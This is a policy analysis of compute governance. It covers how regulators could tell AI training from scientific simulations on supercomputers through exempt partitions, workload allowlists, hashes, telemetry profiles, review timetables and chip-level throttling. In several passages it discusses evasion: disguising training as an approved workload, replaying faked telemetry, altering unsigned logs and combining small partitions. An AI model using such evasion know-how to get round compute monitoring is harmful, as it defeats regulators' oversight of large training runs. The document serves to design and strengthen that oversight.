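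The harshest provision for scientists would require owners to switch off hardware if the treaty's technical body decided that its methods could not give sufficient assurance about it. Without a measured error rate for multi-node simulations, a centre would struggle to provide that assurance from telemetry alone. Reduced monitoring is a benefit of this draft, but a chip-level rule for science should not require a shutdown when a reading is uncertain.

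### Public science centres that train AI

The main objection to exempting sites is that scientific centres are also AI developers. In September 2025, the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an openly available language model. They had trained it on Alps, a supercomputer that also runs the Swiss weather service's forecasts. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about

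6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Alps is not unique. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center used its public machine MareNostrum 5 to train ALIA-40b, a model with 40 billion parameters.

Apertus, which was trained on Alps, would have counted as covered training under some thresholds but not others. It used about six times the computation at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training, but less than the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and far less than the 10<sup>26</sup> in the revoked US order. Alps has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100, so a blanket exemption for the facility would also cover much larger runs in future.

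One reply is to exempt part of a machine. The centre would put simulations on a registered partition and leave AI training on chips under the ordinary rules. Limiting the partition's size would cap what anyone could train there in secret. At a realistic 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, continuous training would reach the thresholds in these times:

| Chips in the exempt partition | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
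|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9½ months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 9½ months |

Under a rule with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a 1,000-chip partition could be exempt with little risk, and the university group's climate model would fit on it. But even 100 chips could reach the treaty draft's lower threshold within a year. A size limit therefore protects science well only if the rule targets the largest training runs.

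The limit also has to apply to connected sites as a group, or a developer could get around it by combining several small partitions. BIS's remote-access rule does this for "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight describes as separate sites that operate as one pool.

Centres like to move nodes between groups of users, but a fixed partition prevents this and leaves some chips idle when demand shifts. The boundary can be flexible if the centre reports each move and the exemption follows the chip's identity number. A partition may also be too small for the largest simulations. For example, a run that needs 5,000 chips will not fit on a 1,000-chip partition, so the centre would have to seek separate approval for it.

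A regulator could also restrict the partition's arithmetic. Scher and colleagues list limits on numerical precision as a way to distinguish AI from other work. An H100 restricted to 64-bit numbers would train AI models about 15 times more slowly than one using 16-bit arithmetic. Older simulation programs would barely be affected, but groups that have adopted lower precision would lose much of their speed. Limits on traffic between chips, also in the draft, would be worse for science because they would slow most large simulations.

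Retained logs can reveal training runs that partitions and size limits fail to prevent. At the speed assumed above, training Apertus would have taken about 4.4 million chip-hours, or 60% of a 10,000-chip machine for a month. A project of that size is easy to find in the scheduler's records, but the records do not prove what it computed, and a large set of climate runs could use as much. If the centre also keeps its telemetry for a year or two, an inspector can compare it with the scheduler's records when a project looks suspicious.

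By the time an inspector reads a facility's logs, the operator may already have trained a covered model, and someone may have copied it. Logs that the hardware has not signed also depend on the operator's honesty, and a government that secretly trained a model at its own national laboratory would have a strong reason to alter them. If the regulator does not trust the operator, or if the exempt partition is large enough to train a covered model within months, the exemption should remove automatic throttling but keep the reporting of flags.

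### Rented chips and small universities

Site registration suits organisations that own large machines. A university group that rents 1,000 chips has no site to register, and a regulator could hardly exempt a whole cloud data centre just because some of its customers are scientists.

A provider could register a research partition and admit only customers it had checked. There is a partial precedent in the VEU application, in which BIS asked cloud providers how they managed their tenants' identities and access. When BIS split the programme in 2025, it also recognised that different parties might own the building, own the chips, secure them and use them. For a rented partition, the provider would be responsible for the inventory and the university for the work, much as LRZ divides duties with its project leaders.

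The licences could last only as long as the rental. In three weeks, each of the group's chips would run for about 3.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles and so need four licences of the size in Petrie's example. The provider would also need licences for replacement chips, because a licence for a failed chip would not work on another. This is feasible for a large provider with automated systems, but small providers may decide that scientific customers are not worth the effort. If only two or three providers offered exempt chips, scientists would probably pay more for them.

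Small universities that own a few servers need a different solution, and the simplest is a minimum size below which no one has to register. The treaty draft's limit of 16 H100s would exempt a department with two eight-chip servers but not one with three. For smaller clusters above the limit, Scher and colleagues suggest moving the chips to a larger data centre and letting the owners use them remotely. They don't consider this too onerous because cloud customers already work that way. It would be harder for a hospital group whose patient data must stay in the building, or a laboratory that connects its chips directly to a microscope.

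A national research network could instead register several universities together, with one inventory, one security plan and one compliance officer. Each university would keep its servers and collect declarations from its own project leaders. The weakness is that the universities share responsibility, so if one lost track of its chips, the regulator should be able to suspend that member alone. This again requires the register to list every chip under the institution that holds it.

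## Accepting declared workloads

A group that rents chips or works at an unregistered centre can instead use a declared-workload allowlist to seek protection for the program it runs. An allowlist gives less privacy than an exempt site can, because someone must still check each job against its declaration. But it can protect a single project on any machine while leaving that machine's other users under the ordinary rules.

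No regulator runs such a list for AI chips, but research computing centres have tried for years to find out which programs their users run, and their results give a fair idea of what a provider could check.

### What the group declares

Suppose that materials scientists want to simulate how a battery material ages. They use the molecular simulator LAMMPS on up to 256 chips, for up to five days at a time. Their declaration might look like this:

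| Field | Example entry | What the provider could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Ageing of a battery material, with a named leader and grant | Its record of approved projects |
| Program and version | LAMMPS, with the release, build number and optional features | A hash of the program |
| Chip count | Up to 256 | The job scheduler's records |
| Duration | Up to five days per run | The job scheduler's records |
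| Numerical precision | Mostly 64-bit, some 32-bit | Counters for each type of arithmetic unit |
| Expected communication | Short exchanges between neighbouring chips at every step | Readings of network traffic |
| Models trained | None | Signs of training in the telemetry |

The communication entry follows from how the program works. *LAMMPS ACE*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory page, explains that LAMMPS divides the simulated space into regions and runs in parallel by passing messages. Each chip therefore mostly exchanges data about atoms near the edges of its region, whereas training combines updates from all the chips. The group should also declare exceptions, such as the Fourier transforms often used in simulations with long-range electrical forces. These transforms involve every chip, and a reviewer who did not expect that traffic might mistake it for training.

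Chip count and duration need firm limits because they cap what a false declaration could hide. At a realistic training speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, one run could hold at most

256 × 432,000 seconds × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

A dishonest group would need 23 such runs to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level at which the treaty draft would prohibit training. It would need more than 2,000 to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the revoked US order. The provider should therefore add up a project's runs as well as check each one.

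Scientists rarely know exactly how long a run will take, so the entries should be maximums, and one declaration should cover every run in a project. Using less than the declared amount should never count as a mismatch. *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* (Weakley, Michael and colleagues) examined 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs at Indiana University between July 2020 and March 2023 and found that 53% never used them.

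### Checking a name or a hash

The easiest check is to read the name that the user gave the job or program, but the name doesn't prove what the program does. Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) point out in *SIREN* that users can change names at will and that unrelated programs often share the name "a.out", the default name that some compilers give to new programs.

Honest users mostly give their files and folders informative names. Twelve volunteers on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, tried SIREN for three months, a tool that records which programs a job starts. File and folder names alone were enough for the researchers to identify nearly all the software that the volunteers ran from their own directories. Names can help a provider sort honest declarations, but they offer no defence against someone who calls a training program "lammps".

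A cryptographic hash is much stronger evidence. It is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. If secure hardware calculated the hash of a program as it loaded and then signed that hash, a match with the approved file's hash would prove that the machine had loaded exactly that file. It would not prove what input the program received, or that nothing else ran beside it.

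How often a program's hash changes depends heavily on the program. On LUMI, Jakobsche and colleagues found a single version of the molecular simulator GROMACS across 215 jobs by two users, and five versions of LAMMPS across 226 jobs. The climate model ICON had 175 distinct program files in 64 jobs, all by one user. An allowlist of exact hashes would have needed one entry for GROMACS and 175 for the ICON user's three months of jobs.

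A program's own file is also only part of what runs, because most programs load shared libraries when they start. Even bash, the standard program for typing commands, ran on LUMI with three different sets of libraries. A container packages a program with its libraries, so a hash of the container covers more of what runs, but the hash changes whenever anyone updates a library.

Fuzzy hashing gives similar files similar hashes by splitting each file into pieces, hashing each piece and joining the results. The software then scores the similarity of two files from 0 to 100. The researchers used this method on a LUMI program with an uninformative name, and one file matched a known copy of ICON at 100 on every measure. Some other ICON files scored 0 against it when the software compared the raw files, but 82 when it compared the names of the functions inside them.

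Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, tested fuzzy hashes on a larger scale. They collected 5,333 program files from 92 scientific applications on a cluster at the University of Basel, and trained a random forest to identify the application from the hashes' similarity scores. About a third of the test files came from 19 applications that the classifier had never seen and was supposed to label "unknown". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of each application's files that it found, averaged 90% across the applications.

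This is a good result for software that nobody has disguised, including programs missing from the list. But the files all came from software that the centre's staff had installed, and none was an attempt to deceive. A developer could probably raise a training program's score by copying in function names and text from LAMMPS. A fuzzy match can help a reviewer find the nearest approved program, but it should not be enough for permission by itself.

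### Matching telemetry to a stored profile

A behaviour profile records a program's normal power draw, memory use and other readings. A match shows that the chips are behaving as they did in earlier runs, but it doesn't identify the program they are running. Centres can often build profiles from records they already keep. Kulkarni, Zhao and colleagues (2026), for instance, combined scheduler logs with GPU readings to describe the power, memory and GPU use of VASP, a widely used materials program, on Perlmutter.

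*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an early public test of recognising workloads from telemetry, using 3,430 labelled jobs. Each classifier received about one minute of seven GPU readings, including power, temperature and memory use, and had to identify which of 26 neural networks was running. A random forest was right 93.0% of the time on a minute from the middle of the job, but on the first minute the best random forest was right only 83.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that loading and preparing data looks much the same whichever network follows.

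A provider should wait a few minutes before comparing a job with its profile. The delay adds almost no risk, since nobody can train a dangerous model in that time, and it could prevent some scientists' jobs from being wrongly flagged as mismatches.

The challenge provides weaker evidence about simulations, because every job trained a neural network. No classifier had to distinguish LAMMPS from GROMACS, or either of them from training. Every network in the test also appeared in the training data, whereas a real provider would regularly encounter unfamiliar programs. The result is more encouraging for scientists who train models, because the 26 classes included SchNet and DimeNet, networks that predict the properties of molecules. That evidence is limited, however, with only 39 jobs for SchNet and 33 for DimeNet.

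Other projects have used coarser readings or attempted a task closer to checking an allowlist. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) measured the power of an entire rack and tried to identify the programs running on it, without assuming how many there were. Its method is relevant to a regulator with no sensors inside the servers. *Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines* (2019) describes a classifier that separates authorised work from illicit programs that attackers run for profit. An undeclared training run is harder to define as illicit, since the same network may be permitted in one project but not in another.

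Profiles fail when the program stays the same but its behaviour changes. Jakobsche and Ciorba note that new inputs and other activity on the machine can both alter a program's readings. They also cite an earlier study that grouped similar jobs by hardware performance counters and sometimes put the same program in several groups, because a different input size had changed its behaviour. A useful profile therefore needs several runs, covering the smallest and largest inputs the research group expects to use.

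Someone must also establish that the profile came from the declared program. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose giving inspectors temporary access to the code. An inspector examines the code and records the readings while the operator runs a permitted workload. Afterwards, the inspector checks only the readings, and asks to see the code again if the readings drift too far or the operator's usual work changes. Scher and Thiergart developed the idea mainly for AI inference and expected it to be feasible within two years, but they admit that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they see is the true code.

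Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator can fake telemetry from the chip or replay an old recording. A centre could play back a genuine LAMMPS run while its chips trained a model. An inspector's own probe on the power cable would make this much harder, because the operator would have to change the real power draw.

### From broad permission to approval of every job

The simplest allowlist would contain only common scientific packages. Fulton, Thota and colleagues at Indiana University report that a significant proportion of supercomputer users rely on existing software rather than writing their own. A provider could hash the official releases of such packages and approve them for all users.

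Records from the same university suggest that official copies would cover less than half of the work. Weakley and colleagues identified 645 applications in jobs that used GPUs. Staff had installed 34% of them, which accounted for about a third of the 540,942 recorded runs. Users had installed the rest, no doubt including some of their own copies of common packages.

A panel of specialists at Indiana also sorted the applications by purpose, examining them alongside the project descriptions researchers had submitted, and assigned 53% to AI work. Nobody measured the panel's accuracy, so the figure describes the mix of software and is not a detection rate. But the method shows that people can sort several hundred programs once and reuse the labels for half a million runs.

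Regulators could demand much more than this. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three things that hardware might verify. Compute accounting measures how much computing a job used. Workload classification identifies what kind of job it was. Detailed workload verification checks facts about a model or its data, such as whether a developer used a certain dataset or ran a safety test. For a simulation, compute accounting may be enough if the threshold is high. Detailed verification suits a laboratory that has declared a training run and must show that it stayed within its terms.

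The strictest option in Scher and Thiergart is workload approval, in which a regulator must approve every workload before the chips will run it. In a related design, an international authority issues the exact low-level code for each permitted use, such as running a specific language model on a specific type of server, and the chips run nothing else. A few AI companies running the same models for months might tolerate this, but a university could hardly do so.

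*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) counts 7,399 jobs from 150 users of one GPU cluster in ten days, or about 740 a day. If a regulator spent ten minutes reviewing each job, the reviews would take 15 people working eight hours every day. Many jobs would wait longer for approval than they took to run. Chemistry and chemical engineering accounted for 68% of the jobs, so approving a few chemistry programs might remove most of the review work.

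A regulator does not need to verify every job to rule out a large training run. Under compute accounting as Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre adds up its verified work and shows that too little computing remains for a violation. Suppose that a centre with 1,000 chips verifies 95% of its chip-hours over 30 days. The other 36,000 chip-hours could supply about

36,000 × 3,600 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 5.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations,

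around a twentieth of the treaty draft's limit. The centre could leave its small jobs undeclared and concentrate on the large ones.

The sum is only as accurate as the declared amounts. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a training run is declared as 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> because they repeat some calculations to save memory. A group might also declare three weeks for a climate run that needs two, and use the extra week for something else.

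A verifier could catch such padding by repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The method was designed for training runs, but it could also work for simulations because they already save their state at intervals. The verifier could restart from one saved state and compare the result with the next saved state. In molecular dynamics the repeated stretch would have to be short, since tiny rounding differences grow quickly and even correct runs of the same simulation soon diverge.

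### A program recompiled every week

Suppose a member of the battery group is improving how LAMMPS calculates the forces between atoms. The group compiles a new version every Monday, and the hash changes each time. A six-month project will produce 26 versions, all doing essentially the same science.

| What the regulator approves | Work for each new version | What it could wrongly accept | What it could wrongly reject |
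|---|---|---|---|
| The hash of one build | A fresh approval | An approved program with unexpected input | Every new build until someone reviews it |
| A signing key | Almost none | Anything that the holder of the key signs | A build that the group forgot to have signed |
| A behaviour profile | None, unless the readings change | Another program with similar readings | The same program on an unusual input |

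Approving each build gives the clearest record, because an inspector can match every run to one exact file. But if a review takes two days, the group has no protection for two days of every week. A reviewer who has accepted 15 minor changes will also probably not read the sixteenth closely. Fuzzy hashes could reduce the work by picking out the versions that differ most from the last one.

With a signing key, the regulator approves a keyholder, who digitally signs each version of the software. The hardware accepts any version with a valid signature. If the scientists hold the key themselves, they can sign a training program as easily as LAMMPS, so the computing centre is a better keyholder. Its server could compile the source code that the group submits, sign the result, and keep a copy of the source for later inspection. The centre could also cancel the key, which would affect all later runs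 at once.

The profile is the most convenient option for an active programmer. But a faster force calculation may change the power draw, so the versions that matter most to the group are also the most likely to cause a mismatch.

The battery group would do best with a key that the centre holds, a broad profile, and the limits of 256 chips and five days. The signature would show where the program came from, and the profile could reveal that someone was using it in an unexpected way. Neither check would delay Monday's build. Approval of each hash suits a weather service better, because it may change its forecasting model only a few times a year and already tests each version thoroughly.

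### Approving a program and approving its lookalikes

If a regulator approves LAMMPS, it permits a program whose source code anyone can read. To abuse that approval, a developer has to defeat the hash or the hardware, or find a way to make LAMMPS itself train a model. If the regulator instead approves any job whose readings resemble those of LAMMPS, it permits an unknown number of programs that nobody has examined, and a developer only has to make a training job produce similar readings.

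Developers may be able to disguise training as an accepted workload without slowing it much. Scher and Thiergart think that developers could disguise training as inference by making it about 20% slower, a delay that a government could easily tolerate. Some scientific programs also use machine learning, so their normal readings may already resemble those of training. An allowlist that accepted anything similar to such a program might accept language-model training too.

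The risk grows with the length of the list. If a disguised training run had a 1% chance of matching any one profile, and the chances were independent, its chance of matching at least one of 92 profiles would be

1 − 0.99<sup>92</sup> ≈ 60%.

A provider should therefore compare each job only with the profiles in the declaration for that job's project. Jakobsche and Ciorba similarly want centres to ask whether a program resembles those that the user or group normally runs. A provider also should not train its general classifier to ignore approved profiles, because every other customer could then exploit the gap.

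The provider should treat a job according to which checks it passes. A signed program with the expected readings can run without review. If the readings are as expected but the program is unidentified, the provider might exempt the job from automatic throttling but still send the flag to a person. If the program is approved but the readings are unexpected, the provider should ask the group about its input before suspecting it of cheating, since a new input is the most common innocent explanation.

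### Python, built-in training and confidential programs

Python scripts are a serious problem for any list of hashes. The computer loads the Python interpreter, which then runs the user's script. The interpreter's hash is the same whether the script plots a graph or trains a language model. On LUMI, one version of Python ran 27 different scripts in 30 jobs. At Indiana, 99% of the runs that the panel classed as AI used Python, so approving the interpreter would have approved almost all of them.

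A declaration could name the script and its libraries as well as the interpreter. SIREN takes a fuzzy hash of each script and identifies imported libraries from the files Python has loaded into memory. A machine-learning library is a reason to look more closely, although scientists also use such libraries for ordinary arithmetic. SIREN cannot yet inspect the contents of containers, and a script can download new code after it starts. The allowlist should therefore never include an interpreter by itself, and a large Python job whose script changes daily is better handled with a signing key and a limit on chip-hours.

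Compiled programs can have a similar weakness. LAMMPS, for example, can be built with an optional feature that runs Python code from the simulation's input file. The declaration should list such features, and the centre's server could refuse to sign a build that contains them unless the group explains why it needs them.

Simulations that train a model as they run call for a different rule. VASP, for example, can calculate the forces between atoms precisely for some steps, fit a fast approximation to the results, and use the approximation for most of the remaining steps. A truthful group cannot write "none" under models trained, and a flag on the fitting stage may be correct. The amount of training is tiny, though. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per example, fitting a neural network with a million parameters to a billion examples takes

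6 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations,

which is about 15 seconds' work for one chip. The field should ask for the size of the model and a maximum amount of training, and a group that stays below the maximum should keep its protection. If the rule allowed 1% of the battery group's chip-hours for training, each run could include up to 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, ample for a small scientific model and far below any threshold discussed so far.

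To list a confidential program, a drug company can give the provider a cryptographic hash without disclosing any code, but the hash is worthless as evidence until someone trustworthy has established what the program does. Under the old US safeguard plans for exported computers, officials could examine any program on the machine. A company would probably prefer a single review by an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, which could then sign later versions.

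Hardware might eventually make even that review unnecessary. O'Gara and colleagues suggest running checks that release only their results inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields code and data even from the machine's owner. Their examples concern AI models and datasets, so someone would still have to write a reliable test to confirm that a simulation isn't training a large model, which may be difficult for a program that can do many things.

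Job size is a further obstacle. The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the host computer, which is enough to protect a job on one chip, but O'Gara and colleagues expect jobs on several chips to need similar encryption hardware on the links between them. They list checks across many servers and GPUs among the unsolved problems. For now, a company running a confidential simulation on 256 chips would have to let at least one outsider read its code, or accept that if the job is flagged, the reviewer will know little about it.

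## Reviewing a flag before slowing or stopping a job

Exemptions and allowlists will not settle every flag in advance, because a site may not have registered or a group may have changed its program since declaring it. Jobs flagged in these cases need an escalation procedure. There seems to be no detailed one for AI chips, so the steps below are a suggestion. Two older policies give some idea of how they might work: a limiter that Nvidia built into gaming cards in 2021, and a US timetable for foreign buyers whom officials cannot inspect.

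### Six steps from a flag to a suspension

Reviewers start with the checks that are least intrusive and take the least effort, and the job normally runs at full speed until experts have looked at it. The time limits would suit a job on about 1,000 chips under a rule with a high threshold.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic recheck | The provider's software | Another hour of readings, including some that the classifier did not use | 1 hour | The flag goes to the next step |
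| Match against declarations | The provider's software | Program signature, chip count, duration and behaviour profile | 10 minutes | The flag goes to a member of staff |
| Question to the site | A named member of the centre's or provider's staff | The project leader's answer and the scheduler's records | 2 working days | A second contact gets 1 more day, then experts review the flag |
| Expert review | Two specialists from outside the project | Telemetry, the program's libraries and, if necessary, its code | 3 working days | The flag lapses, unless the regulator grants one extension |
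| Limited throttling | The regulator, in writing | The experts' report | 7 days | The job returns to full speed |
| Suspension | A senior official at the regulator | Strong evidence of covered training | 14 days, after time to save | The job may resume |

A classifier that misclassifies a program for one hour will probably do the same in the next, so the recheck has to use new information. Counters that show whether the chips are using their 64-bit units would be a good choice. *CloudShield* (2021), a system for detecting attacks on cloud computers, also uses a second test. When a workload's readings look abnormal, the system pauses it and then runs separate detectors for known attacks and known harmless programs, partly to spare staff from false alarms. Pausing first makes sense for an attack that could do its damage in seconds, but training takes days or weeks, so a provider can recheck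 a job while it runs.

Staged checks also protect privacy. *Detecting fraudulent activity in a cloud using privacy-friendly data aggregates* (2014) proposes a coarse check on data that a provider already collects for billing, with a more thorough inspection only after an alarm. The coarse check becomes less effective as the variety of work increases, because more kinds of work look alike. A national computing centre runs hundreds of programs, so it should treat such an alarm only as a reason to look further.

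Staff should ask the site what the program is, whether it trains a model and, if so, how large the model is. These questions should be easy to answer, and staff do not need the code yet. If the answers fit the scheduler's records and the telemetry, staff can close the flag and store the answers for next time.

The expert reviewers have to decide whether the job is covered training, which they can usually do without judging the science. An engineer who knows how GPU programs behave can recognise a climate model without knowing whether its treatment of clouds is sound. Reviewers are therefore easier to find, and a research group does not have to show its unpublished ideas to a rival in the same field.

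Suppose the classifier flags the university group's climate run on a Friday evening. If nobody replies, the time allowed for the site to answer runs out at the end of Wednesday, and the time for expert review runs out at the end of the following Monday. By then the 1,000 chips will have run for ten more days. If they were secretly training a model, they could perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in that time. That is less than half a percent of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the revoked US order, but about a third of the amount at which the treaty draft would prohibit training. This timetable could therefore be fast enough under the order's threshold but far too slow under the treaty draft's.

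### When to act before the review

Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *H* the harm from letting covered training run during the review, and *C* the cost of throttling an honest job. If the regulator waits, the expected cost is *pH*. If the regulator acts at once, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, assuming that slowing covered training costs nothing worth counting. The regulator should therefore act before the review only if

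*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

*H* must exceed three times *C* at the base case's 25% precision, 32 times *C* at 3% precision, and one ninth of *C* at 90% precision.

*p* should be estimated for the specific job, rather than taken from the classifier's average. It should be much lower for a weather service that has never trained a large model than for a new customer whose job contradicts its declaration. The recheck and the match against declarations are useful partly because they separate such cases before anyone has to decide whether to slow or stop the job.

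*H* covers only the harm done during the review. While the regulator can still stop the run, that is the harm of a few more days' training, so the belief that advanced AI could kill everyone does not by itself justify setting *H* so high that the regulator should act on every flag. *H* rises sharply if the run is about to finish or if the developer could copy a dangerous model before the review ends, and acting before the review is then much easier to defend.

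**A long review** increases both sides of the comparison. Suppose that covered training does harm *h* for every hour it runs, and that an honest group loses *c* for every hour of delay. Stopping a job also has a one-off cost *K*, which consists of the work lost since the last save and the cost of restarting. For a review of *T* hours, the condition for stopping at once becomes

*phT* > (1 − *p*)(*K* + *cT*).

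**Checkpointing**, the regular saving of a job's state, reduces *K*. The earlier example of a 2,000-node job on the Frontier supercomputer gives three values for it. To compare them, assume that an hour of covered training on those nodes does as much harm as the loss of 10,000 node-hours of honest work, and that each hour of delay costs an honest group 2,000 node-hours. Both figures are invented. At 25% precision, the results are:

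| How the job saves its state | One-off cost *K* | Stopping at once is justified if the review takes longer than |
|---|---|---|
| On request, just before it stops | 75 node-hours | 3½ minutes |
| Every hour, with no warning of the stop | 1,000 node-hours | 45 minutes |
| Every five hours, with no warning of the stop | 5,000 node-hours | 3¾ hours |

At this precision, stopping a job before reviewing the flag would be justified only if an hour of covered training did at least three times as much harm as an hour's delay, regardless of how long the review took.

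A centre that saves its work often loses less from each stop, but as the table shows, this also gives the regulator more reason under the rule to stop its jobs. The regulator should therefore count everything a centre would lose from a delay. A forecasting centre an hour from its deadline may lose the whole value of its forecast, and good checkpointing does not reduce that loss.

Unlike a stopped job, a throttled job keeps its state, so *K* is close to zero, *T* cancels out, and the condition becomes *ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*. This is a good reason to try throttling before suspension. However, schedulers normally end a job at its time limit, even if it hasn't finished. A job that runs at half speed for three days needs an extra day and a half, and unless the centre extends the limit, the group may lose all its work since the last save.

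The time allowed for review could also depend on how quickly a job could do harm. A regulator might require a decision before the chips could perform 1% of the operations at which the rule applies. At a realistic training speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, the limits would be:

| Chips in the job | Threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
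|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Under the higher threshold, people have time to review nearly all scientific jobs while they run, but under the lower one, no expert could examine a 10,000-chip simulation in 42 minutes. Large jobs would then need approval before they started, or many legitimate ones would be interrupted.

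### When nobody answers: the Unverified List

Time limits are only useful if something happens when they expire, and US export enforcement provides an example. BIS carries out end-use checks to confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine and is using American goods as stated, but it cannot complete them if the buyer's government does not cooperate. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*, a law-firm alert, describes a two-step policy that BIS announced in October 2022. If a government's inaction blocked a check for 60 days after the request, BIS would generally begin adding the buyer to its Unverified List, which brings some restrictions. After another 60 days of inaction, BIS would move the buyer to the Entity List, which brings much heavier licensing requirements.

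BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* notes that the second 60-day period began that same day for parties already on the list. BIS later removed 27 parties from the list after verifying that they were genuine.

A regulation in the Federal Register (2022) made a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" a possible ground for adding a party to the Entity List. The 60-day periods come from an enforcement memorandum issued the same day, so BIS may have changed them since without amending the regulation.

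Under the policy, restrictions on a buyer escalated whether the buyer or its government had caused the delay, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* explains. Matthew Axelrod, then the top enforcement official at BIS, justified this by the risk that US technology would be diverted, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022). This makes some sense, because a government could otherwise protect a smuggler by doing nothing. But an honest company could lose its suppliers after 120 days without having refused anything.

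For chips, the next step should depend on who failed to respond. If a project leader ignores two messages, the flag should go to the experts, who can still examine the telemetry. If the cloud provider never forwarded the messages, the group should not be penalized. If the reviewers miss their own deadline, the flag should lapse, since a regulator that gains from its own delay has little reason to hire enough reviewers. A developer could try to exploit this rule by swamping the reviewers with paperwork, so the table allows the regulator one extension.

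### Slowing a job without asking: Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold chips that recognised a type of work and slowed it without human review. In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, and Nvidia designed its new RTX 3060 to mine at half speed. According to TechPowerUp, the limiter detected typical mining algorithms and lowered the chip's clock speed. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an Nvidia spokesman as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

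Nvidia then accidentally disabled the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter on some machines by releasing a developer driver that contained internal code. The company restored the limiter with a later driver, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports. If a chip maker alone controls a restriction, one mistaken release can change it for many users at once. A faulty update to a workload classifier could similarly slow thousands of simulations overnight, so any such update should first go through trials at a few volunteer centres.

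There appear to be no public reports of the limiter slowing a game or a scientific program by mistake. This is only weak evidence that the limiter was accurate. An owner whose simulation ran at half speed might have blamed the program, and few large research centres use gaming cards. Mining is also easier to detect than training, because miners of a given currency all run essentially the same published algorithm, while AI developers keep changing their models and software.

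Nvidia's limiter did not affect cards already sold. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* comments that slowing those cards could have had legal repercussions. A regulator that used an update to add throttling to existing research chips would face the same objection, and public centres would have a strong case because they budget around a machine's speed.

### Throttling that mainly affects AI

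Better hardware could reduce the harm from a wrong decision. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes four controls on a GPU's memory system. Three of them reduce the size or speed of the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. The fourth limits access to the smaller memory inside each processing core. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, reducing one of these resources to an eighth of its normal level slowed language-model inference by up to 80%. The design has not been built into a chip, and the simulations did not include training. But the phase of inference that processes the user's prompt relies on large matrix multiplications, as training does.

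Ma and colleagues also applied the controls to six sample programs from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. All except FDTD3d slowed far less than the language models. FDTD3d, which repeatedly updates each point on a grid from its neighbours, slowed noticeably when the researchers limited the memory inside the cores. Many climate and fluid-flow programs also work on grids, so a regulator should probably avoid that control. Disabling whole cores slowed nearly every program.

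The benefit for wrongly flagged jobs could be large. Suppose that a control slows covered training by 80% and an honest simulation by 10%. At 25% precision, throttling before review would then be justified if

*h* > 3 × (0.1 ÷ 0.8) × *c* ≈ 0.4*c*,

compared with 3*c* for a control that slows both equally. However, the programs that a classifier confuses with training may be the very ones that these controls slow most. Electronic-structure programs, for example, also multiply large dense matrices. Someone would have to test the controls on full scientific applications, and on the frequently misread ones in particular, before a regulator could rely on the lower figure.

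Ma and colleagues leave the decision to throttle to a separate detection system or an outside authority, whose order the chip would verify cryptographically. They argue that slowing a suspicious model "buys time for investigation". The controls settle within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. Nearly all the delay therefore comes from the review, and a regulator would save little time by preparing a restriction before the experts have finished.

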